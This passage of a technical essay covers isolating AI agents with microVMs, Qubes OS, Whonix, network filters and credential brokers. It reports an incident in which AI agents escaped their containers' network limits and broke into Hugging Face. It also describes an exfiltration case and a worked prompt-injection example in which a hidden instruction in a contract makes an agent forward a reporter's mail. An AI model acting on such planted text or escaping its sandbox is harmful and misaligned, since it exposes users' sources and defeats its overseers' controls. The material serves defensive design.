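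The paper's description of a tiny set of devices is out of date for anyone who turns on Firecracker's newer features. Version 1.13, from 2025, added an optional way to connect virtual devices through PCI, the standard by which most computers attach their hardware. Version 1.16, from June 2026, added a preview of a feature for adding and removing devices while a guest runs. The new PCI code contained a flaw that might let an administrator in the guest crash the monitor or, under further conditions, run code on the host, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed it.

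For a single agent, Firecracker is worth choosing for its smaller set of devices, if the work can run with them, but not for saving 128 MB of memory or a fraction of a second. A malware analyst who has to run Windows samples will need QEMU or something similar. Guan and colleagues needed Windows guests, graphics cards and read-only shared folders, so they ruled out the minimal monitors.

As in the Cowork theft, a stronger boundary doesn't help if the agent leaves by another route. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their containers' restricted network and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet through a flaw in a package server that they were allowed to use. Replacing each container with a virtual machine but keeping the same server would have left that route open. Cloud Native Now nevertheless opens its case for microVMs with this incident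 and concludes that "the container was not enough".

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Kernel flaws from the spring of 2026 are a better argument against sharing a kernel. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) describes Copy Fail as a flaw in a Linux kernel module (an optional part of the kernel) that lets a local user gain higher privileges. Dirty Frag is a related set of flaws in several networking modules. Both affected seven versions of Amazon Linux's kernel, from 4.14 to 6.18, which span about eight years of Linux releases.

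An attacker must first run code on the machine, and an agent runs code all day. According to AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), Dirty Frag also requires a system that lets ordinary users create certain network sockets or their own user namespaces (private sets of user accounts for a process). The attacker may then gain access to kernel memory and, through it, administrator rights.

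AWS describes these flaws as local privilege escalations, not container escapes. But a container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who can alter kernel memory may be able to remove the container's restrictions, then reach the host's files and every other container on the machine. A filter that blocked the necessary system calls would have stopped the attack, but nobody had a specific reason to block them before the flaws became public.

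In a virtual machine, the same attack gives control of the guest's kernel. This endangers everything in the guest, but the attacker must still get past the hypervisor and the device code to reach the host. For example, AWS published its Dirty Frag bulletin on 7 May and planned to have patches in every region of Fargate, its service for running customers' containers, by 25 May. Fargate runs on Firecracker, according to Agache and colleagues, so a customer who exploited the flaw in the meantime should have gained control of only a guest, not a machine shared with other customers.

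The permanent fix is a kernel update. AWS advised users who could not yet install it to stop the affected modules from loading or to turn off user namespaces. The second option is a problem for some lightweight agent sandboxes, which rely on user namespaces. By 13 May AWS was also tracking a third variant, Fragnesia, which did not affect Amazon Linux because Amazon Linux does not include the faulty module. This is a good reason to leave unneeded parts out of any kernel, including a guest's.

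### SideKernel and the demand for isolation

SideKernel, the sandbox by Prasakis, runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. Its monitor uses macOS's built-in virtualization software to start a small Linux kernel with an Ubuntu file system. SideKernel checks both against fixed hashes. A small program in the guest connects the user's current folder and communicates with the host over a virtual socket, a direct channel that bypasses the network. The login for the model service stays on the host, where a proxy adds it to the agent's requests.

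Each session starts a new guest, but a "save" command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions. The agent can request a file from outside the shared folder, and the user approves or refuses the request on the host. SideKernel also automatically makes any network port opened in the guest available on the host. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to offer the host a malicious service, and that it can read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder. If the user runs the save command after a hostile file has taken over the guest, later sessions will start from the compromised system.

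Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 yes-or-no tests of features, such as whether pasted images reach the agent and whether software survives a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel, wrote the tests and scored the results. The tests did not measure speed or include any attacks. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, so the argument that it is safe depends on the general design of microVMs.

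In his survey of 68 agent users, 35 had never used a sandbox. Of those, 21 had never considered it, and nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow.

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) stresses speed much more, arguing that developers skip a sandbox if it starts slowly. Partly for this reason, Docker built its own monitor for macOS, Windows and Linux, and it says Firecracker's published figures do not apply to that monitor. The survey, though small, suggests that Docker would gain more users by making setup and file sharing easier. Docker's claim that its sandboxes leave "no path back to the host" is also too strong. Prasakis found that Docker Sandboxes automatically shares the current folder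 and that changes travel in both directions, so an agent could plant a script there for the user to run later.

### The guarantee and its limits

Guan and colleagues designed their agent to become administrator on every machine it attacked, and it sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure. They therefore kept every essential control on the host, reasoning that an agent with full control of a guest can switch off any firewall or monitoring program inside it. They rejected containers because containers share the host's kernel, and kernel access rules because these operate at the same privilege level as the agent. Restricting only the network would have left memory and devices unprotected. They chose QEMU with KVM, which runs the whole guest as an ordinary process on the host, so the guest would need an escape flaw to gain more access than that.

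The researchers say that the remaining ways out of the virtual machine all require previously unknown flaws in well-maintained software. Their later review found one small exception, a configuration mistake that software patches would not have fixed. A firewall rule checked each packet's source address but not the interface it arrived on, so a guest could fake the address and send one-way packets to a few services on the host. The researchers rate the risk as low and report no breach.

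The guarantee is therefore conditional. Code in the guest cannot read or change anything on the host beyond what the user has connected to the guest, provided that:

- the processor, and the IOMMU if the guest has a real device, enforce their rules correctly;
- the hypervisor sets up those rules correctly;
- the device code copes with any request a hostile guest can make;
- the configuration gives the guest no access that the user did not intend.

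Everything on this list belongs to the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the host's kernel, which runs the monitor and carries out its disk and network requests.

The isolation also protects only the host. An ordinary guest, including Tails in a virtual machine, has no protection from the host, whose software handles its memory, disk, keyboard input and screen. Some processors can encrypt a guest's memory so that the host can't read it, but a typical desktop virtual machine doesn't use this feature. A reporter who suspects that a laptop is compromised therefore gains no protection by opening the contract in a virtual machine on it.

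### Snapshots and what they leave behind

A snapshot saves a guest's state so that the user can return to it later. A disk snapshot freezes the virtual disk's file and writes later changes to a new one, much as a live system lays a writable layer over its read-only image. A full snapshot also copies the guest's memory and processor state to the host's disk, so the guest can resume mid-task. Firecracker has offered full snapshots as a finished feature since version 1.13.

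A malware analyst can easily reset a virtual machine by taking a snapshot of the clean guest before the agent runs a sample and reverting to it afterward. Reverting undoes the sample's changes to the virtual disk, but it does not restore files in a shared folder or recall data that has already left over the network. It also removes the orchestrator's log if that was in the guest, so the analyst has to copy the log out first.

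A full snapshot of a guest with 8 GB of memory can take up 8 GB on the host's disk, and it contains everything that was in memory. That may include the key to the model service, the text of the contract and the conversation with the model. Encrypting the guest's virtual disk does not help much, because a snapshot taken while the disk is unlocked probably contains the disk's encryption key too. Suspending a guest usually writes its memory to disk as well. On a rented service, the copy is on someone else's machines. AWS, for example, offers microVMs that keep their state for up to eight hours.

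Deleting a snapshot, or a whole disposable virtual machine, normally only marks the space on the host's disk as free. The old data may remain until something overwrites it, and a solid-state drive can keep older copies in areas that ordinary software cannot reach. The host may also have written parts of the guest's memory to swap space or backed up the virtual disk. Even after the files are gone, the monitor's logs and list of recent machines may show that the guest existed.

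Full-disk encryption on the host protects this leftover data once the computer is off, as long as nobody obtains the passphrase. Someone who wants to leave no trace on the disk can run the virtual machine from a RAM-only live system with swap turned off, and keep the virtual disk and any snapshots in memory. On the 16 GB laptop from the earlier budget, however, a guest with 8 GB of memory and one full snapshot of that memory would take up all 16 GB, leaving none for the live system or the virtual disk.

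## Dividing the agent system among separate virtual machines

A virtual machine puts a strong boundary around a guest but none between the programs and files inside it. Suppose one guest holds the orchestrator, its key to the model service, a suspicious PDF and the session log. If the PDF exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, the attacker's code runs with the user's permissions. It can then read the key, rewrite the log and change the orchestrator's settings for later sessions. The host is unharmed, but the attacker has the key and the user can no longer trust the log. One user in the forum thread *How can i securly(albeit comparatively) use Claude , Claude code on QubesOs?* similarly tells a beginner that Claude Code can damage only the guest it runs in, but that prompt injection threatens all the data in that guest.

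Separate user accounts inside the guest would keep the four apart only until someone exploited a flaw in the guest's kernel, such as Copy Fail. With several guests, the attacker has to get past the hypervisor instead. Anthropic splits its hosted agent service in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the orchestrator runs apart from the sandbox that executes code, credentials stay outside that sandbox, and an append-only log records every model call, tool call and result. The split also makes the service more reliable, because a run used to end whenever its container died.

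### Five guests

On a single computer, the same idea leads to five guests.

| Guest | What it holds | What it can contact | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | The orchestrator and the current conversation | The tool, secrets and log guests | The conversation, and the power to request more tool runs |
| Tool execution | One file and the programs that examine it | Only the orchestration guest, to return results | That file, and the chance to return false results |
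| Secrets | The key to the model service | The model service, through the network guest | The key and the text of every request |
| Network | The network card and its drivers | The internet | The destinations and timing of encrypted traffic |
| Log | A copy of every message and result | Nothing | The whole record |

The secrets guest is the hardest to design. Qubes OS, described below, has a tool called Split GPG that keeps private encryption keys in an offline guest. Other guests can send it data to sign or decrypt, but they never receive the keys. A model service, however, requires its key with every request, so the guest that holds the key needs a network connection. That guest can run a small proxy, like the one SideKernel runs on the host, that adds the key to each request and sends the request only to the model service. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can still run up the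 user's bill through the proxy, but cannot copy the key and use it later.

The log guest should accept new entries and refuse every request to read, change or delete old ones. A compromised orchestrator can then send false entries but cannot remove the earlier ones that show how the attack began.

### Qubes OS

Qubes OS is a desktop operating system built around this kind of division. It runs each area of the user's work in its own guest, called a qube, and shows all the windows on one desktop, with coloured borders that identify each window's guest. Qubes OS's *Supported releases* lists 4.3 as the only series that still gets security updates. Qubes OS (2026) released patch version 4.3.1 on 11 June 2026, ten days before support for 4.2 ended.

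Its hypervisor, Xen, runs directly on the hardware instead of inside an ordinary operating system. A privileged virtual machine called dom0 creates and deletes the others, controls which requests may pass between them, and draws the desktop. Dom0 has no network connection, and the user does not run ordinary programs in it.

An attacker could compromise an entire Qubes OS system by taking control of either the hypervisor or dom0. Qubes OS's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* slightly overstates the protection when it argues that the attacker has to subvert the hypervisor, since it also acknowledges that guests can reach some of dom0's code. That code includes the programs that handle the guests' virtual disks and about 2,500 lines that display their windows. Qubes runs QEMU's much larger body of device code in separate small guests rather than in dom0.

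An ordinary guest gets its system files from a template, which it can read but not change, and stores only its own private data. The user updates the template once, and every guest based on it has the new software after a restart. A program that an agent installs in the system folders disappears at the next restart, but a script hidden in the home folder remains. A compromised template compromises every guest based on it, so the agent's guests should have their own template that the agent cannot change.

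The network card and the USB controllers belong to separate guests, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in a Wi-Fi driver gains control of the network guest, not dom0. This protection depends on the IOMMU, and according to the FAQ, a separate network guest brings no real security benefit without one.

The disposable virtual machine is the most useful feature for work with hostile files. Qubes OS's *How to use disposables* describes several kinds. An unnamed disposable gets a random name, such as disp1234, and Qubes deletes it when the first program started in it exits. A named disposable keeps its name and runs until the user shuts it down, which erases its changes. Since version 4.3, Qubes can also start unnamed disposables in advance, which suits an agent that needs a fresh virtual machine for every command.

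Guests communicate through qrexec. A guest requests a named service, such as opening a file, in another guest. Dom0 checks the request against a list of rules and allows it, refuses it or prompts the user. The rules can refer to the guest making the request, the target, the service and a short argument. They don't cover the data that follows, which matters a great deal when an agent makes the requests.

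Each of these guests uses memory, and they cannot share a graphics card. A local model in Qubes therefore needs a second graphics card assigned to its guest, or it has to run on the main processor.

### One suspicious PDF

Suppose a reporter receives a PDF from an unknown sender and wants a summary:

1. The reporter copies the unopened file from the email guest to the orchestration guest. File previews are off in both, because drawing a thumbnail means interpreting the file.
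2. The orchestrator requests a disposable without a network connection. Dom0 checks the rules and starts one from the agent's template, and the orchestrator sends it a copy of the PDF.
3. Programs in the disposable extract the text and return it, up to a fixed size.
4. The orchestrator adds the text to the conversation and passes the request to the secrets guest, which adds the key and sends it to the model service through the network guest.
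5. If the model asks for another command, the orchestrator runs it in the disposable. Otherwise it shows the reporter the summary.
6. The orchestrator has meanwhile sent every message and result to the log guest. When the work is finished, dom0 deletes the disposable.

If the PDF exploits a flaw in the extraction program at step 3, the attacker controls a guest that holds the PDF but has no key, no log and no internet access. The attacker can do little more than return false text. The sample reporter in Qubes OS's *How to organize your qubes* takes a related precaution, opening every attachment in an offline disposable because a document may try to contact its sender when someone reads it.

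Planted instructions get further, because the text has to reach the model at step 4. Qubes can convert a PDF into plain images of its pages inside a disposable, which removes malicious code hidden in the file format. The resulting file is larger, and searching it requires text recognition. Conversion also removes text in exactly the same colour as the page, but a model that reads images can still read any instruction a person could see. The misled model may then request harmful commands, but these run in the disposable, which contains little they could damage.

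The conversation itself is less well protected. If the reporter adds a document from a second source to the same session, the prompt will also contain the first PDF's instructions, and the model may apply them to the second source's text. Each source needs a separate session, preferably in a newly started orchestration guest.

The reporter in the Qubes example also has a rule never to copy files or text from a less trusted guest to a more trusted one. Step 3 brings text from a hostile file into the orchestration guest, which breaks this rule unless the user trusts that guest no more than the PDF. This is the main reason to keep the key and the log out of the orchestration guest.

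If a user opens a document for editing in a disposable virtual machine and saves it there, Qubes sends the changed version back and overwrites the original, which can damage the file. Opening the document with the view-only option avoids this.

### Whonix

Whonix, a system for using Tor, consists of two virtual machines. The gateway runs Tor and connects to the internet, while the workstation runs the user's programs and can reach the internet only through the gateway. In Tails, the firewall that enforces Tor shares a kernel with the agent, so an agent with administrator rights can switch it off. An agent that gains administrator rights in a Whonix workstation still has no other route to the internet, and the workstation does not contain the user's real network address.

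Whonix divides the system only into a gateway and a workstation. An orchestrator in the workstation is in the same virtual machine as its key, the hostile files and the log, so the PDF from the earlier example could still steal the key. Qubes and Whonix work better together, with the Whonix gateway between the secrets guest and the network guest. Qubes includes Whonix templates, and the Qubes developers recommend Whonix to anyone who needs privacy as well as security.

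According to the release notes for Qubes OS 4.3, users can no longer switch a Whonix workstation to an ordinary network guest by mistake, or open its files and links in a disposable that isn't based on Whonix. An orchestrator running in a Whonix workstation would therefore need a Whonix-based disposable for its tools.

### Letting the agent manage guests

In the PDF example, the user decides in advance which guests exist and which requests they may send one another. An agent could do more if it created guests itself, for instance to test a malware sample on three versions of an operating system. The Qubes Admin API supports this by letting a chosen guest send requests to dom0 to create, start or change other guests.

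This permission can undo the separation without any flaw in Xen. Suppose a reporter keeps a source's documents in an offline guest. If an agent can change the guest's network setting, it can put the guest online. If it can clone guests, it can copy the documents into one it controls, and if it can modify templates, it can plant a program in every guest based on them. Dom0 would correctly carry out each of these as an ordinary administrative action.

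Rutkowska (2017), in *Introducing the Qubes Admin API*, admits that careless use of the interface would let users "shoot ourselves in the foot". Her main safeguard is that Dom0 tags each new guest with the name of the guest that created it, so a rule can restrict a managing guest to those it created. By default, Admin API calls also don't let the managing guest run commands inside the others. She had company administrators in mind, and she accepts that whoever chooses the software can always choose malicious software. Fear of getting caught somewhat deters a human administrator, but not a model following planted text. The threat-model section of Qubes OS's official *Admin API* documentation reads only "TBD".

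Schose's qubes-mcp applies the tag idea to AI agents. *Autonomous AI agents inside a Qubes-isolated sandbox* (Schose, 2026) explains that the agent works from one control guest and can manage only guests with the tag "ai-managed". The agent itself can't add or remove the tag. If it asks about any other guest, dom0 returns "not found", whether or not the guest exists. All the agent's guests reach the internet through a single guest, and only the user can choose what that guest connects to.

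Schose built the project in stages and reported which ones he had tested. By 25 May, the tested stages covered creating, cloning and deleting guests, running commands in them as administrator, moving files between them, attaching some devices, the single network exit, and disposable guests that each run one task. Six days later, *qubes-mcp design review* (Schose, 2026) listed everything through stage F2 as tested, with eleven services in dom0. His original plan had two more stages, which would harden the control guest and let a phone connect to it. He did not describe the tests, and he asked the Qubes developers to look for leaks he had missed.

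One of those developers, Marek Marczykowski-Górecki, replied that he would be "very careful" about letting current models change a system unchecked, because they often make destructive mistakes even without prompt injection. He accepted the plan to keep sensitive guests out of the agent's reach, but expected people to want the agent for actual work, not just "empty mockups". The design's main weakness is that the tag protects only the guests outside the group. Once the reporter puts real documents inside the group, an agent with administrator rights there can read and delete them.

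Marczykowski-Górecki suggested that the user could confirm destructive actions, or review a written plan before the agent carries it out, but noted that someone who knew enough to check the plan might not have needed the agent. He also questioned a rule that lets any of the agent's guests copy files to any other, and asked whether copying to and from the control guest would be enough. His version is safer against hostile files, since a compromised tool guest could otherwise pass malware directly to the others. He added that Qubes' rules can't limit the value an agent gives to a setting. They can let the agent change a guest's network connection, but they can't restrict it to one particular connection. Enforcing that restriction takes extra code in dom0, the most trusted part of the system, where any mistake would affect its security.

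Salt Bridge, another community project, lets an agent run commands, read and write files, and change firewall rules in a fixed list of guests. Its documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Salt Bridge*, warns that the tool "narrows Qubes isolation by design" and that anyone who compromises the agent's guest compromises every guest on the list. If a user listed all five guests from the earlier table, separating them would provide little more protection than using a single guest. Salt Bridge does not prompt the user for individual commands. The documentation describes the project as new code and reports no security tests.

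Limiting an agent to a fixed list of commands looks safer than letting it run any command. The forum post *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System* proposes this for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer. The agent and its keys are in one virtual machine with network access. A script in dom0 accepts three actions (opening a web address, searching the web and installing a program) and carries them out in the user's other virtual machines. The post reports no tests, but claims that a destructive command from a misled model would have "no path to execution" because it would match none of the three actions.

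The published script does not support this claim. It checks which characters the target guest's name contains, but not whether the agent should have access to that guest, so it would accept the name of a guest that stores passwords. It inserts the rest of the request into a command line without checking it, a well-known type of flaw called command injection. An attacker who controls what the agent sends could add commands that would run in the target guest, with administrator rights for the install action. The fix is to pass the address or program name as data that no command interpreter reads, and to accept only names from a list.

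Human approval is also weaker here than it looks. The design relies on Qubes to prompt the user before any change, but the prompt appears before the script has read the request, so it cannot show which program or guest is involved. The script then displays a notification asking whether to install the program, but proceeds without waiting for an answer. Even with these mistakes corrected, a valid web address can carry stolen text to an attacker's site. One reply to the post adds that read-only actions can also be unsafe, such as reading a password file.

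The PDF task needs none of these powers. An ordinary Qubes guest can already request a disposable, and the user can write a rule that lets the orchestration guest run commands in new offline disposables and nowhere else. The agent can then run any command on the PDF, but it never names another guest, changes a network setting or touches a template.

### Traces left by disposable guests

When Qubes deletes a disposable, the guest disappears from the menus and the user can't start it again. However, a running disposable writes its changes to temporary storage on the computer's internal disk, and some of that data may remain after deletion, as with any virtual machine. *Qubes Disposables*, a page on the Whonix wiki, links to a discussion about disposables not running entirely in memory. It also lists requests for Qubes to wipe a guest's memory at shutdown and to offer a start-up mode that keeps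 nothing.

The official instructions are easy to misread on this point because they describe a disposable as stateless and say it "vanishes from your system", without discussing what someone could recover from the disk. In the FAQ, the Qubes developers are clearer that they claim no special privacy for guests outside Whonix, and they explicitly include disposables. Disposables are meant to get rid of infections, and they do that well.

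By default, Qubes encrypts the whole disk except the boot partition, so a thief who steals the laptop while it is switched off can read very little. But a border officer who compels the reporter to give up the passphrase may be able to recover parts of the leaked PDF from a disposable virtual machine deleted weeks earlier.

Members of the Qubes community have built ways around this, and the guide *Ephemeral DVMs in fully ephemeral thin pools* provides scripts for several of them. One script creates a new encrypted storage area at every start, puts the disposables in it, and keeps the key only in memory. After shutdown nobody has the key, so the reporter cannot hand it over. However, the script saves the key in a file system that can be swapped to disk, so a careful user would first turn off swap in dom0.

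Two of the guide's other scripts keep the disposables' storage in memory. The guide recommends 20 to 24 GB of RAM for the compressed version and 32 GB for the uncompressed one. When the author's friends ran disposables entirely in memory on 16 GB machines, the guests crashed or the desktop froze. The guide estimates that compression lets 3 GB of memory hold 6 or 7 GB of data, but PDFs and archives are usually compressed already and would shrink much less.

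Dom0 keeps its own records, including logs that contain the names of guests. In *Really disposable (RAM based) qubes*, a forum user explains that overwriting individual log files does not work reliably on a solid-state drive, and recommends stopping dom0 from writing them. The name of a deleted log file can still leave a trace in the file system, so the guest also needs a name that reveals nothing, rather than one like "ministry-leak". A participant in *An Open Dialogue on Truly Disposible Qubes* notes that throwaway keys protect a guest's storage but not its memory, so they do not help if someone seizes the computer while it is running.

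The closest Qubes equivalent to a RAM-only system is an unofficial mode that also loads dom0 into memory. *Qubes OS live mode* lists a minimum of 16 GB of RAM with compression, or 24 GB without, to run several guests comfortably. Tails needs 3 GB. A reporter with an ordinary laptop may therefore have to choose between separating the agent from its keys and leaving nothing on the disk.

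## Network access, credentials and other openings

Whichever of these the reporter gives up, the agent still needs some connections to be useful, and it can do harm through them even if the virtual machine has no flaws. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) points out that code in a sound microVM can still send out private data, probe internal services, attack other systems on the internet and use any credentials it finds. Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company whose Sandbox service runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. Vercel (2026) listed the microVM and the network controls as separate boundaries when it offered researchers a bounty for breaking this service.

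### Model services and package servers

Almost every agent needs a connection to its model. Prompts leave the guest over this connection, along with every document the agent has read, and the model's replies come back, including any tool requests that planted text has influenced. The user can narrow the connection by letting the guest reach only the part of the model service that answers prompts. In the Cowork theft, the stolen files went to the same service's file storage.

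Some providers also run tools on their own servers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists one that fetches web pages and another that connects to outside MCP servers. A firewall around the guest doesn't block these connections, because they start at the provider. A web address can carry text from a leaked contract, and Anthropic warns that website publishers may log the addresses fetched. It is safer to switch such tools off or, where possible, restrict them. OpenAI's web search, for example, can be set to use only stored pages.

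Agents install software from package servers, so malicious packages can enter the guest through them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on npm, the main package service for JavaScript, in which one hijacked account and one automated build system spread 32 infected packages. A further wave in May 2026 included the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Provenance is a signed record of where a package came from and how it was built, and it does not guarantee that the package is safe.

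The names of requested packages leave the guest, and much more can leave if an attacker takes control of the package server. The guest's firewall allows this traffic because it goes to an approved address, and the server's own connections follow separate rules. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an agent that can take over an approved service can reach whatever that service can reach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the break-in at Hugging Face described earlier began this way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials.

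GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. The package server should connect only to the registries it serves and should refuse administrative requests from the guest. Its normal traffic varies little, so an alert on long connections or large outgoing transfers should produce few false alarms. Someone with one laptop can avoid most of this work by installing the tools first and cutting off access to the package server before the agent opens a hostile file.

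### Shared folders and output files

The agent can read everything in a shared folder and, unless the folder is read-only, its changes reach the host at once. University of Cambridge guidance on Docker Sandboxes warns that each extra folder widens what the agent can read or change, and explains how to add one as read-only. Docker also has a "clone mode" that stops the agent from writing to the host's copy of a project. Read-only access protects the files from damage but not from theft, so the folder should still hold only what the task needs.

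An agent's output files can do harm after it has finished. Docker's *Security model* lists several kinds that run during ordinary programming work, including build files, editor tasks and Git hooks. Git hooks are scripts that the version-control program Git starts automatically, for instance when the user saves a set of changes. They don't appear in Git's usual comparison of old and new files, so a programmer can review the whole comparison and miss one. The list also includes settings for AI tools, where an agent in a guest could leave instructions for the next orchestrator that opens the folder. That orchestrator may be running directly on the host.

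A reporter who wants a summary can copy out a single plain text file when the session ends and leave these files behind. A formatted document is riskier because opening it on the host may load an image from an internet server that the guest could not reach.

### Clipboard and USB devices

With a two-way clipboard, the guest can read a password that the user copies on the host, and it can replace copied text before the user pastes it. Oracle's *Security Guide* for VirtualBox, a popular program for running virtual machines, says that the shared clipboard is off by default in new machines. The user can also limit sharing to one direction. Sharing from host to guest is enough for pasting a question to the agent, but the guest may be able to read everything the user copies while sharing is on.

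Qubes requires separate key presses to send text out of one guest and deliver it to another. According to Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text*, only the chosen guest receives the text, and Qubes then clears the shared clipboard. However, a malicious guest could open a new window just before the user pastes and receive a password meant for another guest. The developers suggest a setting that stops new windows from taking over the keyboard, but have not confirmed that it always works.

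SecureDrop's *Managing clipboard access* describes a stricter arrangement for journalists who use Qubes. By default, SecureDrop blocks copying between its virtual machines and others, partly because someone might paste a password into a message to a source. An administrator can allow copying in each direction separately.

A USB stick can bring in hostile files, and the guest can write stolen data or malware to it for the user to carry to another computer. Oracle warns that a guest given the whole device can also change the disk's hardware data and its partition table, which records how the disk is divided. Qubes OS's *Device handling security* advises attaching as little as possible, so a single partition is better than a whole disk, and a disk is better than the complete USB device. Attaching less also helps protect the guest from a hostile stick, because the guest has less unfamiliar data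 to interpret. If the agent only needs to read one file, the user can copy that file into the agent's guest instead of attaching the stick.

### Filtering outside the guest

The firewall has to run on the host or in another guest, out of the agent's reach. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, rates the strength of such controls from 0 to 4. A proxy setting that a program can ignore scores 1. A score of 4 means the thing to be protected is absent, as in a guest with no network device.

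A virtual machine's ordinary network modes do not filter the guest's traffic. VirtualBox's default, NAT, makes the guest look like a computer behind a router. Oracle warns that NAT lets the guest reach the host's loopback interface, where programs offer services meant only for the host, often without a password. In bridged mode, the guest has the same network access as the host, including to printers and colleagues' machines. An internal network, which connects guests only to one another, is a better basis for a filter because the agent's only route out can be through a second guest that runs the firewall.

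The firewall should block everything the user has not specifically allowed. At first this will block things the agent needs. Cambridge's guidance is to look up the blocked request in a log and allow the address only if the project needs it.

Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documents a detailed version of this design. It has an open mode, a mode that blocks all outgoing traffic, and a mode with the user's own list of allowed names and addresses. The default is the open mode, which is odd given Tuttle's argument that network controls belong in the security boundary from the start. With a list of names, an encrypted web request goes through these steps:

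1. Code in the guest looks up a website's name through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. The firewall applies the list to this lookup.
2. The code opens a connection. The host redirects it to the firewall, whatever the guest's own settings are.
3. The firewall reads the website's name from the start of the connection, where it is normally visible before encryption begins, and compares it with the list. It also refuses any address in a range that the user has blocked.
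4. If the name is on the list, the firewall passes the encrypted traffic on without reading it. If the user has attached a special rule to that name, the firewall decrypts the request, applies the rule and encrypts it again.

Rules based on IP addresses are easier to get wrong. They work for any kind of traffic, but they override the name rules, so allowing a very broad range opens the whole internet. A list that contains only addresses also leaves DNS unrestricted, and code can hide data in the names it looks up. An analyst who allows one private server by its address may not realize that the guest can still send data out through DNS.

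A request can also get past rules that filter by website name, because the name visible at the start of a connection may differ from the one inside the encrypted request. When many websites share the same servers, some servers accept the mismatch and deliver the request to a site that isn't on the allowed list. Vercel recommends allowing names whose servers host no other sites, or adding a rule that makes the firewall decrypt each request and correct the name inside.

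The user can change the network rules while the guest runs. For example, they can leave the network open to install tools, then block it before the agent reads a hostile file. If the change fails, the old rules remain in force, so the user has to confirm that it succeeded before giving the agent the file. Starting with the strict rules is safer where the work allows it.

### Keeping the key outside

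SideKernel and the secrets guest described earlier both add the key to a request only after it has left the agent's guest, a method called credential brokering. Vercel's firewall does the same on its hosts, and Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a similar feature in April.

The firewall has to decrypt a request to add a key to it. Vercel creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the guest's programs trust it, so they accept the firewall as the other end of the connection. The firewall inserts the key and sends the request to the real service over a new encrypted connection. Because the firewall handles these requests unencrypted, it is part of the trusted computing base for everything in them.

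The rules can restrict a key to certain requests, such as those to one part of a service. But in Vercel's system, a request that matches no rule still goes through without the key. The attacker in the Cowork theft supplied their own key, so a request like theirs would still succeed unless the user added a last rule rejecting everything else. Such details are easy to miss. Tuttle's sample policy is described as adding the credential for only one operation, but its code adds it to every request to the service.

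Vercel's rules can check a request's path, method, query and headers, but not its body, which contains a program's request to use a tool such as web fetching on Anthropic's service. To block those requests, the user has to send the traffic through a separate proxy that reads the whole request. Vercel supports sending traffic through such a proxy, but the user has to write the proxy's rules.

Even with a broker, a misled agent can use the key for anything the rules allow. This is much more dangerous with a key to someone's email than with a key to the model service.

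### A hostile document and a mail key

Suppose a reporter asks an agent to summarize an emailed contract and draft a reply to the sender. The agent runs in a virtual machine with an open internet connection and a mail key, which lets programs read and send the reporter's messages. The contract contains hidden instructions for the model to find other messages about the story and forward them to an outside address.

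The orchestrator extracts the contract's text and sends it to the model. If the model follows the planted instruction, it generates a request to search the mailbox, and the orchestrator runs the search with the reporter's key. The orchestrator then sends the messages it finds to the model provider in the next prompt. The model generates another request to forward them, and the mail service sends them because the key is valid. The attacker now has the names of other sources, even though the virtual machine has worked as designed. If the agent also sends out the key, the attacker can read new messages until the reporter revokes it.

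A list of approved network addresses would not have prevented the forwarding, because the agent needed the mail service for its task. A broker would have kept the key from being copied, but the agent could still have forwarded the messages unless the broker blocked sending.

The reporter can do the same job without giving the agent a mail key. The reporter saves the contract and attaches a copy to a new guest on a read-only virtual disk. The firewall blocks all traffic except prompts to the model service. A proxy outside the guest replaces any key in those prompts with the reporter's own and refuses requests for the provider's web tools. The agent reads the contract and writes a summary and a draft reply to a plain text file. The reporter checks the draft and sends it from a mail program on the host.

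The model may follow the planted instruction again, but the search fails because the guest has no access to the mailbox. If the agent tries to contact the attacker's server, the firewall blocks it. The hidden text can still distort the summary or add something unwise to the draft, so the reporter has to compare both with the contract. The extra work takes a few minutes, and a successful injection can no longer expose the reporter's other sources.

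The contract's text still goes to the model provider, which may keep it.

### What the model provider keeps

Pulling out a Tails stick erases the orchestrator's log from memory but has no effect on the provider's records. Anthropic and OpenAI publish these terms for programs that use their models through an API, the interface for software:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Deletes them within 30 days | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; its Responses API also stores replies for at least 30 days by default |
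| Uploaded files | Keeps them until the user deletes them or they expire | Keeps them until the user deletes them or they expire |
| Reasons for keeping content longer | Legal duties; up to two years if its safety systems flag the content | Legal duties, or a need to protect its services or other people |
| Zero data retention | Needs approval; normally excludes the newest models | Needs approval; OpenAI may exclude particular models for particular customers |

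Anthropic's pages differ slightly on the first row. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the 30-day limit for API users generally, while the developer documentation says that Anthropic does not retain conversations by default except with certain models. Someone protecting a source should assume 30 days. For the excepted models, which include Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, *Covered Models* requires retention for at least 30 days, on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic lets some eligible business customers use these Fable models without retention for a limited time.

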